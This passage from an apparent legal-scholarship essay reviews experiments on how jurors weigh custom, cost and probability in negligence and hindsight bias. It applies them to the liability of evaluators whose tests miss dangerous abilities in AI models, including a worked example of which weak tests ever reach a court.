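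Participants found the defendant negligent 77 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of companies would have taken the precaution, and 49 per cent of the time when 10 per cent would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost had no significant effect. Jaeger then repeated the experiment with 111 people and a much larger difference in cost, with the precaution costing either a ninth of the expected harm or nine times that harm. Custom still mattered, as participants found negligence 77 per cent of the time when the precaution was common and 59 per cent when it was rare, but cost still had no significant effect.

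A third experiment, with 60 people, varied the share of companies that would have taken the precaution from none to 90 per cent. Negligence ratings rose fairly steadily with that share, with no obvious jump when the precaution became majority practice. An evaluator that stopped after five attempts should therefore not expect jurors to find it careful enough just because slightly more than half of its peers would have stopped there too.

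Following custom did not always protect the company either. In the first experiment, 42 per cent of participants found the company negligent even though 90 per cent of similar companies would have done the same and the precaution cost more than it would have saved. Jaeger suggests that some participants applied something closer to strict liability. Hindsight may also have contributed, since every case ended with an injury.

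Tobia and colleagues object that Jaeger's instructions defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which might have led people to think about what others ordinarily do. Jaeger replies that, according to other research, the exact wording of jury instructions seldom has much effect. Custom may also have masked any effect of cost.

Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, therefore left custom out and ran five more experiments with 1,046 people. In the first, a farmer called Dylan chose a cheap method that could cause a landslide and destroy a neighbour's barn. The safer method cost either $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was either 0.2 per cent or 20 per cent, and the barn was worth either $4,000 or $400,000. This time cost did matter. On a scale from 1 to 8, participants rated Dylan's negligence at 5.9 on average when the safer method cost $6 more and 4.3 when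 it cost $100,000 more. But the average rating also rose from 4.7 to 5.6 when the landslide was more likely, whether or not the safer method was worth its price. The value of the barn did not affect the ratings.

Some verdicts clearly contradicted the formula. In another experiment, participants judged a scenario in which Danny built a cricket field without a safety net and a ball injured someone in the park next door. In one version, the net would have cost $14,400 and removed a 1 per cent chance of a $600 injury, an expected loss of $6. Participants still found Danny negligent 69 per cent of the time.

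When a company owned the cricket field instead, the cost of the net had no significant effect. Jaeger cautions that this result may have been due to chance, but it is discouraging for an organisation that wants to tell a jury that a second round would have cost $200,000. Of the three inputs, only the probability of harm had a significant effect in all of the first three experiments.

### Between the average and the ideal

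Custom may be only part of people's idea of reasonableness. Tobia's *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* proposes that "reasonable" mixes what is common with what is good. According to Jaeger's 2021 summary, Tobia asked people about quantities such as the calories a person eats in a day, the books a person reads in a year and the interest rate on a loan. Some people gave the average amount, others the ideal amount, and others the reasonable or "legally reasonable" amount. The reasonable amount usually fell between the average and the ideal.

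If people thought about elicitation in the same way, and knew that evaluators typically made five attempts but ideally would make fifty, they might call fifteen or twenty reasonable. The evaluator in the network test would then fall short even though it had followed custom. *Hooper* allows roughly this result, and is stricter than Bolam. Tobia and colleagues later surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries and found a "subtle commonality" in how respondents judged reasonableness, so this way of judging may not be limited to Americans.

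### From floods and audits to AI tests

The therapist experiment is probably closer to capability testing than the flood experiment is, because a therapist, like an evaluator, has to predict danger from limited observation. A second round of testing might have found nothing, but jurors who know about a break-in might assume that the second round would have revealed the ability. The flood experiment could not measure that mistake, because the bridge operator would certainly have prevented the flood.

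The flood jurors also had 60 years of river levels to consult. Evaluators have no such record, and Kneer notes that people have more reason to treat an outcome as evidence when the probabilities are hard to assess. A break-in might therefore affect jurors more than the flood did, and it would be harder to show that they were wrong.

The results on custom probably carry over less well to evaluators. Jaeger could tell participants that 90 per cent of companies would have taken a precaution. In a real case about an evaluator, the parties would dispute what the custom was, so jurors might rely more on the harm they can see.

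Almost all of these participants also read or heard a short case and decided alone, while real jurors deliberate together. In England a judge would normally decide the case and give written reasons. Having to write down why the evaluator might sensibly have stopped resembles the remedies that have reduced hindsight bias, but the idea that this would work as well in court is only a guess.

### Cost estimates and peer opinion after a break-in

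The Hand formula looks particularly vulnerable to hindsight when a court applies it to a test. After a break-in, jurors may overestimate how likely the model was to have the ability, how likely a better test was to reveal it, and how likely somebody was to misuse it. If they raised each probability by half, they would multiply the apparent value of the second round by almost 3.4. In the earlier example, its expected benefit would rise from $165,000 to more than $550,000. Jaeger's results suggest that people also give probability more weight than the formula does, which would make this effect worse.

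Even an estimate the evaluator wrote down before the break-in might not persuade everyone, because Kneer's participants abandoned their own earlier ratings once they knew about the wreck.

Peer practice is less exposed to hindsight, because a later break-in doesn't change what evaluators were doing at the time. Solomon, who criticizes leaving breach to juries, proposes rules that presumptively defer to custom, statutes and the market. Courts applying Bolam defer further. But the expert witnesses will usually know about the break-in too, and some may persuade themselves that they would have run the second round.

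A court could reduce this problem by giving independent evaluators the records of the first round, mixed with records from other tests, and asking whether they would have stopped. The evaluators would be in much the same position as the planning committee in the flood experiment. They should not be told about the break-in even after they answer, since Kneer's results suggest that answering first does not protect people from hindsight once they learn the outcome.

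This would not reveal a mistake that the whole field shares. If every evaluator used a scaffold that lost track of long attacks, the independent evaluators might all say they would have stopped after five failures. The break-in could be the first sign that they were wrong, and a court that excluded all evidence of it would protect the bad practice along with the careful evaluator.

### The weak tests that no court sees

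Hindsight can distort only the cases that reach a court, and very few evaluations will. 杜 and 林's Taiwanese study of how judges assess audits, *法官對審計品質之評估*, notes that investors often sue an auditor only after the company has failed. Outsiders' claims against evaluators also often come only after a failure.

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which one in ten has a dangerous ability. Half the models get a weak test that detects the ability 20 per cent of the time, and half get a strong test that detects it 90 per cent of the time. The weak tests will miss the ability in about 40 models and the strong tests in about five. If one missed ability in 20 leads to harm that somebody traces to the model and sues over, courts will see about one in 250 of the weak tests and one in 2,000 of the strong tests.

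Kamin and Rachlinski worry that harsh judgments in hindsight will make people spend too much on safety. In this example, an evaluator that runs a weak test has only about a 1 in 250 chance of being sued, so it may spend too little. These errors do not reliably cancel out. A jury may find that the unlucky evaluator took inadequate care even though it ran a strong test, while 498 weak tests, 38 of which missed a real ability, never come before a judge.

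Because of this selection, judges would also see almost no ordinary null results, so they would have little idea how often similar tests were followed by no harm. An official who inspected a random 50 of the 1,000 evaluations would see about 25 weak ones, and in most cases would not know of any harm that might bias their judgment.
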